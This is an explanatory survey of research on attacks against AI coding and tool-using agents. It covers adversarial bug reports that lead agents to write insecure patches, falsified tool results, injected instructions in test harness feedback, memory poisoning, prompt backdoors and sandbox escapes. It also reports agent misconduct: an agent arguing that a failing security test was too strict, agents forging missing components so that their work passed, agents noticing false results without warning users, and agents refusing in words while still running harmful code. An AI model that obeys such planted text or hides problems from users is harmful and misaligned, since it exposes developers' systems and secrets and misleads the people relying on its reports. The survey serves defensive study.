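When Trad and colleagues gave their three models reports in the style of SWExploit, the attack succeeded in 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts. They had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five weaknesses, so these rates are only roughly comparable with those of the original attack.

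Przymus and colleagues had a small open model write 51 bug reports about five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask, rather than starting from known bugs. They gave the reports to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which produced a patch for every one. Two security experts judged that 46 of the patches (90%) achieved the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Reports | Goal reached | Failed the tests | Within the normal range | No new failures |
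|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Attack the servers that run the tests | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Waste effort on pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Make the agent do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 51 | 46 | 12 | 4 | 35 |

"Within the normal range" means that more tests failed than before, but no more than the project tolerates because of unstable results. The 35 patches without new failures may include some of the five that missed the attacker's goal, so between 30 and 35 patches reached the goal without causing a new failure. Passing also means less here than in SWEADV. These reports did not describe a real bug with its own tests, so passing shows only that the patch broke nothing the project already tested.

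Half of the patches that undid a security fix failed the tests, probably because developers sometimes add a test when they fix a vulnerability. All ten patches that attacked the test servers passed. They contained test code that could leak secrets or contact an outside computer, so running the tests could itself cause the harm.

Peng and colleagues allowed the attacker a single attempt, made by adding plausible developer's advice to the report. They tested three agents with four models and counted a success only if the patch fixed the bug, passed all tests and contained the intended weakness. Attacks succeeded much more often when the request seemed ordinary. Requests for extra logging, which exposed sensitive data, succeeded in 40.7% of cases with the agent OpenHands and GPT-5 mini. The two most susceptible models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, had average attack success rates of about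 14% across four kinds of weakness. The other weaknesses required code that models have learned to treat as unsafe.

An honest developer could also copy such advice from a website into a report. The agent would receive the same text, so a vulnerable patch does not prove that the person who reported the bug was an attacker.

### Insecure patches without an attacker

Agents also write insecure code that passes its tests when nobody is attacking, but this seems fairly rare when they fix ordinary bugs. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) found no vulnerabilities in agents' patches for SWE-bench, while Peng and colleagues found weaknesses in 4.3% to 6.0% of the correct patches from four models. In SWEADV the share was 74% to 83%, even though that benchmark counted only the weakness each report was meant to produce. The adversarial reports must account for nearly all of the weaknesses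 it counted.

Insecure code is much more common when the task itself involves security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe only what the code should do, and hidden tests check function and security separately. Six agents with models from 2026 produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for at most 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 24.7%, so 72% of its working solutions were insecure. That is far above the rate for SWE-bench, at least partly because every task comes from code that once had a vulnerability.

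In one run, Kimi K3 tested its code diligently but missed the security flaws. The agent rebuilt a component that imports files, wrote 27 checks, found and fixed an error with damaged files, and extended its checks to 33. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. In other runs, Kimi's own tests revealed a security problem, but the agent argued that the test was too strict.

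Part of the problem is that the requests don't ask for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The added sentence did little to prevent weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data the program should withhold.

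Results on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks, are similar. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of working solutions. According to Zhao, one of the benchmark's developers, the agent with the most working solutions solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of all tasks securely. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), the agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93.0% of the tasks and the security tests on 28.5%. Security has improved, but the gap between the functional and security rates has widened.

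Agents also copy weaknesses from a project's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five models 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. It fell from 91.0% to 42.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by at least 25 points for every model, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

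When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable solutions for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. They could often recognise the problem but had not fixed it before submitting the code. The figure covers only vulnerable solutions, so it does not show how often the same review would raise false alarms on secure code.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, call such cases silent failures. They confirmed 170 in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. The agent left out a necessary protection in 48% of these cases, introduced a new vulnerability in 31%, and added an incomplete protection in 21%. Some systems had a separate reviewer agent, which let the vulnerability through in those systems' three most common failure patterns. The analysis covers only failures that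 remained at the end of a run, so it cannot show how many others the reviewers stopped.

### Detecting the reports and the patches

A project can check the report, the patch or both for an attack. Trad and colleagues tried all three with four LLM judges. Some judges received guidance on what makes a report suspicious. They also ran two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, on the patches.

| Material checked | Checker | Average accuracy | Attacks caught |
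|---|---|---|---|
| Report | LLM judges without guidance | 44.5% | 27% to 47% |
| Report | LLM judges with guidance | 62.3% | 50% to 60% |
| Patch | Bandit | 29.3% | 10% to 13% |
| Patch | Semgrep | 49.5% | 32% to 40% |
| Patch and analysers' findings | LLM judges | 55.4% | 40% to 50% |
| Report, patch and analysers' findings | LLM judges | 65.9% | 40% to 73% |

For the LLM judges, the last column is estimated from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms). The scores are consistent with test sets in which roughly 80% of the cases were attacks and the judges raised almost no false alarms. Accuracy is a poor guide on such a set because a filter that flagged everything would score about 80%. The judges' weakness was missing attacks. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught about 70% of them when given all the material.

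Trad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 600 missed attacks by the reason the judge gave. In 359 cases, the judge mistook the harmful part for an ordinary repair or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would not include.

Filters designed for other kinds of attack did worse. Two versions of LlamaGuard, which looks for harmful requests, caught none of the 51 reports by Przymus and colleagues. Two versions of PromptGuard, which looks for prompt injection, caught three between them. Chen, He and colleagues found that a detector of harmful content did no better than guessing, since the reports contained no harmful language. Peng and colleagues found that a safety instruction to the repair agent helped somewhat. For requests that exposed sensitive data, it reduced the attack success rate with Kimi K2 from 54.2% to 43.3%, still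 far above the 0.8% rate without an attack.

The best single filter in the study by Przymus and colleagues was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short custom instruction. It caught 24 of the 51 adversarial reports (47%) and also flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports from one project. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 incoming reports (1%) are adversarial. The filter would catch 47 of them and flag 297 of the 9,900 genuine reports, so about one in seven flagged reports would be adversarial. GPT-4.1-mini caught fewer attacks and flagged 34 of the 100 genuine reports.

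After the repair, the static analyser CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. GitHub's Copilot raised a security concern about 30 of them, but it displayed only one of these as a prominent general comment. Many of the others were in a section for low-confidence comments that a reviewer has to open. Combining o4-mini with Copilot's review would have stopped 35 of the 51 attacks if a human reviewer had acted on every relevant comment.

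Static analysers also produce many false alarms. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examined patches from runs without an attacker. The analysers flagged 195 possible vulnerabilities in patches by OpenHands, of which manual inspection confirmed 44. They flagged 54 in patches by SWE-agent, of which 4 were confirmed.

There is less evidence on human review. A software developer and a security specialist examined the reports by Przymus and colleagues and found them plausible at first glance. They thought closer human review would stop most of them, though reports that ask to undo a security fix or make pointless changes would be harder to spot. This is expert opinion about a known set of attacks and does not measure how often busy maintainers would detect an attack they did not expect. The attacker also spends less than the defender. Writing a report cost about $0.0003, while screening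 it with o4-mini cost about $0.003 and running the repair agent cost about $0.87.

Another option is to test the patch for security as well as function. The system in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* attacks the changed code before accepting a patch and returns any successful attack to the agent, for up to five rounds. This improved security in every reported configuration and largely preserved function.

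An agent's patch can pass a security test without fixing the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a patch that stopped a reported crash, but the underlying error continued with no visible sign. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function that was active when the program crashed in 81% of its patches, although the cause often lies elsewhere. A patch that suppresses the crash would pass a check that only repeats the original exploit.

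## False results returned to an agent that runs code

An attacker can falsify the results an agent receives from running a program without changing the program itself. The agent then gets a wrong answer even though its code is correct and runs without errors.

Running code shows only what one program produced from particular inputs in a particular environment. The result seems conclusive because the computer follows the program exactly, whereas a model that rereads its answer may repeat its own mistake. The research on self-checks partly supports this trust in running code, since oracle tests helped every model that received them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still recommends treating a patch that passes its tests as a hypothesis about correctness.

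### What a result depends on

Even if the accounts agent's script for adding up the supplier's invoices contains no mistakes, something outside the script can make the total wrong.

| The result also depends on | In the invoice example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supplier's spreadsheet | The file lists an invoice twice |
| Services | A website that supplies exchange rates | The website returns a false rate |
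| Environment | The installed software that reads spreadsheets | An altered version skips some rows |
| Output channel | The software that passes the printed total to the model | The total changes on the way |

A review of the script would find no error in any of these cases. The agent's row count would probably pass too, because the count reads the same file with the same software. Running the script again would give the same wrong total unless the fault was temporary.

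The environment can make a result misleading even without an attacker. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, describes agents that could not download a software component their program needed, so they built a fake one outside the patch they would submit. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a component. The programs passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed in a clean container, which lacked the forged files.

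### A correct query about the wrong person

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, show how a service can corrupt an agent's answer. They studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The model usually calls one tool at a time and reads each result. In a newer arrangement, it writes a single program that calls all the tools and passes values between them. This saves time and text, but the model normally sees only the final output, not the intermediate values.

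In one example, a user asks which doors Emma may open. The agent's program calls a tool to get Emma's passkey, then uses the passkey to look up the doors in a database. The attacker controls the passkey tool and makes it return John's passkey instead. The query runs without error and returns genuine records, so the agent reports John's doors as Emma's.

The program and the query are correct, and the database is accurate. When the model finally checks whether the output answers the request, it has little evidence of an error, because a list of doors looks equally plausible for either person. To detect the error, the agent would need another source that links passkeys to names.

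Felendler and colleagues list this attack as a problem only for agents that write one program. This seems to overstate the difference from agents that call tools one at a time. Such an agent would see the passkey, but it could not tell from the letters and digits whose passkey it was. Their proposed defence against this class of attack inspects the generated program before it runs, but in this case the program was correct. They report that their combined defences blocked all the attacks they demonstrated, although they did not test attackers who knew about the defences.

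The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and does not report a success rate for each attack, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

### False data and hidden instructions

In a different kind of attack from the same study, a tool returns an error message that contains an instruction. While rewriting its program to fix the error, the agent follows the instruction and creates an administrator account for the attacker. The attack works only if the model follows the planted text, and the new program visibly does something the user never requested. A filter could look for the instruction, and a reviewer could notice the extra step.

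With the passkey, the agent carries out only the user's request. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar case with a payment, where an agent can follow the intended steps and still send money to an account number the attacker supplied. A defence that stops agents from obeying text in tool outputs would not prevent this, because the agent has to use the value to do its job.

Some attacks combine false data with injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes content with a falsified origin, such as an outsider's comment that appears to come from a project's maintainer. The false origin gives the agent a reason to follow the instructions in the text.

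### How readily agents accept false results

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) defines the trust gap as the difference between how reliable agents assume tool outputs are and how exposed those outputs are to manipulation. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond when code returns false numbers. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool that ran the models' code. After each successful run, they multiplied every number in the output by a factor fixed for that problem. Small errors changed a number's size by at most a factor of two, and large ones by a factor of about 2 to 101. In half the problems, the numbers also changed sign.

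The table shows how often the models solved the problems unaided and how often they gave a false number as their final answer. It covers six of the 14 models and the average for all 14.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Gave the false number, small error | Gave the false number, large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% |
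| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Average of 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% |

Even on problems that the models could solve without the tool, they gave the false number in 33.5% of cases with small errors, so inability to do the arithmetic does not explain these results. The large differences between models with similar arithmetic skills suggest that resistance depends on how a model treats tool results. Instructions to use the tool may have encouraged some models to defer to it.

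Six models adopted 40.2% of false results when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so trust alone does not explain the gap. Still, a test that puts false results in a prompt could greatly underestimate how often an agent adopts them when its own tools return them.

Some models gave the false answer even when their reasoning showed signs of a problem. When Qwen3 235B adopted a false number in reasoning mode, its reasoning mentioned some kind of conflict in 96.0% of cases and the correct value in 64.2%, but it warned the user in only 6.9%. Most models made more tool calls when the results were false. Repeating a calculation did not expose the error because the same distortion applied every time, and an agent could easily treat the matching results as confirmation.

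Instructing the six models to verify conflicting results reduced their adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% and barely affected accuracy when the tool worked properly. Adoption was lower for addition than for powers and logarithms. This is mildly encouraging for the accounts agent, although a model can estimate the sum of two numbers far more easily than the total of several hundred invoices.

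False results can also be worse for an agent than no results. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions and available actions the same and changed only what its tools returned. In a small pilot with a calculator, Qwen2.5 7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems with true results, 52% with no results and 14% with false ones.

Their search experiments suggest that agents can recover from false results if they later receive true information. On questions that require several facts, the same model's F1 score was 44.8 with accurate search results, 39.1 when only an early result was misleading, and 4.7 when every result was misleading. An attacker who controls the only service able to answer a question can prevent this recovery by returning false results every time.

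Testing a service beforehand does not fully protect an agent. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,970 test cases built around tools that behave normally while an agent explores them and cause harm only when the final request meets certain conditions. The paper's specially trained detector let through 4.2% of the harmful final requests and blocked 5.0% of the harmless ones. Its combined score for safety and usefulness fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100 on cases unlike those in its training. If a service gives the accounts agent the correct exchange rate for yesterday, that is only limited evidence that it will give the correct rate for today.

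### Attackers inside the development process

Coding agents depend heavily on feedback from software that other people run. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls one such component, such as a backend service, a test harness (the software that runs the tests) or a build job. The attacker cannot change the agent's model, instructions, tools or local files, or make the agent contact the component. The agent contacts it because its task requires it.

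An agent can't simply ignore messages from a component such as a test harness, because it needs reports of failed tests to repair its code. But the harness's legitimate role in reporting failures gives it no authority over another developer's files or passwords. The attack reaches these through the agent, which treats the feedback as help with the failure and acts on it in its own environment.

Fu and colleagues built a to-do list application in four programming languages and asked agents to investigate a failing test. They tried ten attacks meant to waste resources, expose information or change the developer's system. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the unwanted action. All the credentials were fake. Five models ran in mini-SWE-agent, with 15 trials for each combination of model, language and attack. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). Gemini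 2.5 Flash was the most susceptible (99.0%) and GPT-5.4 mini the least (86.3%).

The commercial agents Codex and Claude Code resisted the attacks better than mini-SWE-agent did. On the Python application, attacks on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 84.7% of the time in mini-SWE-agent and 61.3% in Codex. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time in mini-SWE-agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Two of the ten attacks never succeeded in either commercial product. But part of this resistance depended on how the attacks were worded. After the researchers reworded three attacks that the products had largely resisted, those attacks succeeded in 33% to 73% of trials. Both products ran with settings that let them act without a person's approval.

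Fu and colleagues used three of the attacks to test whether the source of the feedback mattered. They placed identical text in three locations and made sure that the agent read it each time.

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| A response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

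Each figure comes from 45 trials, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance. Like the arithmetic experiment, this one suggests that agents give special weight to what their own actions return. Tests with planted documents may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent handles the same text in runtime feedback.

One attack targeted the sufficiency check directly by prolonging the agent's cycle of repairs and tests. The agents had no step limit, and the attack succeeded in 85.3% of trials. In the successful runs, the agents continued for exactly as many rounds as the attacker had chosen, either 50 or 100. With 100 rounds, they processed 2.7 million to 45 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), compared with 3,700 to 9,500 for the normal task.

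An attacker with a live component can also respond to what the agent does, whereas someone who supplies a file has to prepare it in advance. In one experiment, the component based each message on the agent's previous actions and led the agent through three stages. All three models tested completed every stage in all 15 trials.

Warnings were a poor defence. After a general warning that feedback might be unsafe, the attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. A detailed list of prohibited actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. The list did not account for who requested an action, which can determine whether something like changing a file's permissions is right or wrong.

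The study used one small application, so success rates in real projects may differ. It measured whether instructions in feedback led to unauthorised actions, but no attack consisted only of a false report that a failing test had passed.

### Judging an agent by what it executed

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tests agents that write and run code at a user's request. Its 57,000 tests cover 25 risky situations, such as reading sensitive files or stopping important processes. The four types of attack differ mainly in what the attacker can write or change. The table gives average success rates for requests in ordinary language across seven combinations of agent and model.

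| Attack | What the attacker controls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request | 59.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Execution results or the code about to run | 71.8% |
| Memory poisoning | A fabricated record of earlier conversation | 73.3% |
| Prompt-based backdoor | A hidden rule in the system prompt, activated by a trigger | 20.3% |

Ba and colleagues ran every test in a container and then inspected its files and processes rather than relying on the agent's own account, because an agent can refuse in words and still run the harmful code. They counted an attack as successful if the harmful change had occurred, even if the agent had written a refusal. If the agent agreed but nothing changed, they recorded only an attempt. Agents' reports of success on ordinary work need the same kind of check.

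The models were fairly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4o had the highest overall attack success rate (69.3%). GPT-5 mini had the lowest (48.0%) and refused most often.

To separate the effect of the agent's design from that of the model, Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 in two agents. OpenInterpreter runs the model's code directly, while OpenCodeInterpreter first checks it for forbidden operations and isolates it. The stricter design reduced the success rate of memory poisoning from 87.1% to 66.9%, but the success rate of indirect injection rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%.

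That rise is weak evidence of trust in false results, because the attacks on the two agents differed. In OpenCodeInterpreter, CIBER replaced the model's code with harmful code just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. In OpenInterpreter, it altered the execution results, and the model had to read them and write the harmful code itself. The average of 65.5% for OpenInterpreter's three models is therefore the better estimate of how often false feedback led an agent to act. That figure covers only harmful actions, because CIBER did not measure whether agents accepted wrong answers.

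### Forged test logs

Few studies have directly measured what agents do when someone falsifies a test log. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites RepoGuardBench, a benchmark for attacks through test logs in code repositories. The arithmetic experiment falsified numbers and the experiments with runtime feedback added instructions, but none of them changed a test's verdict from fail to pass.

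The evidence about false failures is better because agents produce them by accident. When models wrote tests with wrong expected outputs, they often broke correct programs while trying to pass those tests. A forged failure would probably have a similar effect, and the agent would have even less reason to doubt it if the test was part of the project.

A forged pass gives the agent no error to investigate. Its effect can be estimated by extending the earlier calculation. Suppose that the attacker replaces a share *f* of all verdicts with a pass and that the agent believes them. The probabilities of accepting a right and a wrong answer become

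a′ = (1 − f) × a + f

b′ = (1 − f) × b + f

With the invented values used earlier (*p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.2), the share of delivered answers that are right falls from 87% to 83% if the attacker forges a tenth of the verdicts, and to 70% if half are forged. If every verdict is forged, the share is 60%, the same as without any check. An agent that sometimes doubts a pass would do better, but there is no published figure for how often agents do.

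Rerunning a test helps only if the second run avoids the component that falsified the first result. The clean container exposed the fake software components because the agents had no access to it.

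## What a sandbox prevents and what it leaves open

Developers mainly use containers and other sandboxes to protect a computer and its data from the code that an agent runs, although a clean container can also expose a false result. This protection matters when an adversary has influenced that code. For example, the supplier's spreadsheet might lead the accounts agent to write a script that adds up the invoices and also sends the supplier its competitors' prices. A sandbox can stop the script from sending the prices, but it does not check whether the total is right.

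### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox combines several restrictions, and each limits a different kind of harm.

| Restriction | Harm it limits | What can still go wrong with the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| File access | The script reads or changes files unrelated to its task | The supplier's own file, which the script needs, contains a false amount |
| Network access | The script sends data to an outsider or downloads more code | A permitted service returns a false exchange rate |
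| Credentials | The script copies passwords or access keys | The agent misuses an account that it has permission to use |
| Processor time and memory | An endless or very large computation makes the computer unusable | A short, fast script produces the wrong total |
| Disposal after use | Altered files or software affect later tasks | The wrong total has already left with the answer |

A sandbox can allow some kinds of file access and block others. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains that Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, can open a folder with read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. Read-only access to the supplier's spreadsheet would also protect the agent's check a little, because the script could not alter the file before the check reads it.

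A sandbox often sends all network traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of permitted addresses. The proxy can also protect credentials. Willison (2026), a software developer who tests sandboxes, describes products in which the code sees only a placeholder for an access key, and the proxy inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved service. Malicious code can't copy the key, but it can still use it in requests to those services.

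Limits on processor time and memory usually apply to a single run of a script, so they do little against termination poisoning. Defending against it requires a budget for the whole task.

Discarding the sandbox removes whatever the code changed inside it, but many agents also keep notes or project files between sessions. Anthropic warns that text planted in such files is loaded again each time the agent starts.

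### A wrong total from a working sandbox

Suppose the supplier's file lists one invoice twice. The agent's script adds up the file without breaking any sandbox restriction, so the run succeeds but returns the wrong total, and the log contains nothing unusual.

Anthropic describes a similar problem with stolen data. If a manipulated tool result leads an agent to send data out through a permitted request, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore inspects tool results before they enter the model's context. This may catch planted instructions, but a duplicated invoice contains no instructions for the inspection to find.

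A sandbox normally doesn't change the probability that the check accepts a right answer (*a* in the first section's calculation) or a wrong one (*b*). But it can make the check worse if it cuts the agent off from independent evidence. Without access to the company's order records, the accounts agent has nothing to compare with the supplier's figures. An operator can avoid this by giving the agent read-only access to the records it needs for checking while blocking other network traffic.

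The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. Its example is a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Tighter permissions would fix that problem but not the duplicated invoice, because the accounts agent has permission to read the file and report a total.

Anthropic uses sandboxes to limit an agent's "blast radius", its term for the damage the agent could do. But the damage from a wrong total occurs outside any sandbox, when the company pays the supplier.

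### An early experiment with 95 tasks

In 2024, He and colleagues tested how much a container protects a computer from an agent that obeys harmful requests. Their agent used GPT-3.5 to turn a user's request into operating system commands. They gave it 95 tasks, such as reading confidential data, altering important files or using up the computer's resources. The model generated commands for 90 of them. When the agent had full access to the computer, 76 of the attacks succeeded.

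The agent succeeded in 24 of the 25 tasks that attacked confidential data, 30 of the 35 that involved altering data, and 22 of the 35 that threatened the computer's availability. The researchers then ran the agent in a Docker container with suitable restrictions, and the container blocked every attack the model generated. They concluded that training a model to refuse harmful requests would not be enough without limits on what it can access.

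The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and the researchers assumed that the server was secure and that the programs the agent ran had no flaws that would let an attacker take control. More recent models can find such flaws. The tasks also measured damage to the computer, so the perfect result is not evidence about wrong answers.

### Exhausting a hosted interpreter

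Many companies pay a model provider for a code interpreter instead of running their own sandbox. The interpreter runs the model's code on the provider's servers. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested whether models would use these interpreters for work that could exhaust the processor, memory or disk. The benchmark, CIRCLE, has 1,260 prompts. Sixty ask for such work openly. The other 1,200 pair each of 60 other tasks with each of 20 innocent-sounding reasons, such as a need to tune a system's capacity.

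Chua gave the prompts to seven models from Google and OpenAI, ran the code they wrote and had GPT-4.1 classify the outcomes.

| Model | Refused | Asked a question or offered a safer task | Wrote inadequate code | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
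| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

The models rarely refused, and the one that refused most often, o4-mini, also completed the most tasks. A company therefore cannot rely on the model to keep resource use down and needs limits that apply whatever the model does.

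Chua treats the completed tasks as evidence of severe vulnerability, which seems too strong. The prompts were designed to stay within the usual limits of such interpreters, including 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory, so a completed task may have done no harm. Timeouts are also ambiguous, since many of the Gemini timeouts may show that Google's documented 30-second limit worked as intended. Chua found no published time limit for the other providers, so customers cannot tell how well a hosted interpreter would contain a runaway script.

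A resource limit can also affect the answer. If the accounts agent's script runs out of time on a very large spreadsheet, the agent might process the file in parts and get the right total, or it might add up only the first part and treat that as enough. CIRCLE did not test this, but its category for inadequate code includes programs the model had simplified too much to do what the prompt asked.

### Four agents and sixteen attacks

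The 2024 experiment compared an agent with full access to one in a container. Real products combine several protections, and the details differ between products. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-source assistants that work with a user's files, accounts and messages. OpenClaw is the original and the most popular. IronClaw is a version built for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

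The comparison rests on an analogy with operating systems, which enforce their rules without relying on users to behave well. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's software should treat the language model the same way, because someone can always manipulate it. They tried 16 attacks, which reached the agent through messages from another person or a malicious skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do). As in CIBER, they judged the attacks by their effects on the computer, not by what the agent reported. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

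The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each agent.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
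| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

No agent withstood every attack, but Nanobot blocked all five that targeted the sandbox. These five tried to change the agent's program or settings, or to extract its system prompt, credentials or other secrets. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed to block one because of what Pirch and colleagues call minor mistakes, and OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, blocked none. Correctly implemented sandboxing therefore stopped the attacks within its scope. Nanobot's result depended on the researchers switching on its sandbox, which is off by default and works only on Linux.

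Pirch and colleagues emphasise that IronClaw fell to only seven attacks, and attribute this to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. Nanobot also fell to seven, although more of the attacks applied to it.

NemoClaw puts a sandbox around the whole agent. The container protected the agent's program and credentials from the outside, but all five attacks on the separation of users, skills and memory succeeded. Different users' data were presumably inside the same container, so it could not keep them apart. In all four agents, an attacker could read another user's data and make the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. If two suppliers could write to the same accounts agent, one might be able to get the other's invoices.

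The four agents also put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but no agent in the study isolated its tools in a similar way by design. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool only the data it needs and labelling where each piece of text came from. This could stop a note in the supplier's file from affecting unrelated work, but it could not stop a false amount from affecting the total.

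Most of the tests used one open model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters. Most of the attacks on IronClaw still worked when the researchers repeated them with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, though some had to be reworded first. This supports their view that the weaknesses lie in the software around the model.

### How Anthropic contains its agents

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main products. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on separate servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, and the container's files last only for the session. Claude Code works on a developer's own computer. Its sandbox lets code read files, but allows changes only inside the project's folder and blocks the network by default. The sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts.

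Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic gave it a stronger boundary. Its code runs in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and can access only the folder the user has selected, while the user's credentials stay outside. At first the agent's loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out but still runs the code inside. The company says this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the code can use.

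Anthropic also tries to make its models resist prompt injection, but does not rely on this alone. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A sandbox is supposed to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Anthropic also describes several failures. In one of them, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a request to send access keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on files and network access would have prevented this.

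In another case, outside researchers showed that a malicious file in a Cowork folder could lead the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the permitted list. The sandbox worked as designed, but the data still escaped. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests from the user's own session. It used to think of the list as a filter on destinations, and now regards each permitted address as granting access to every function available there.

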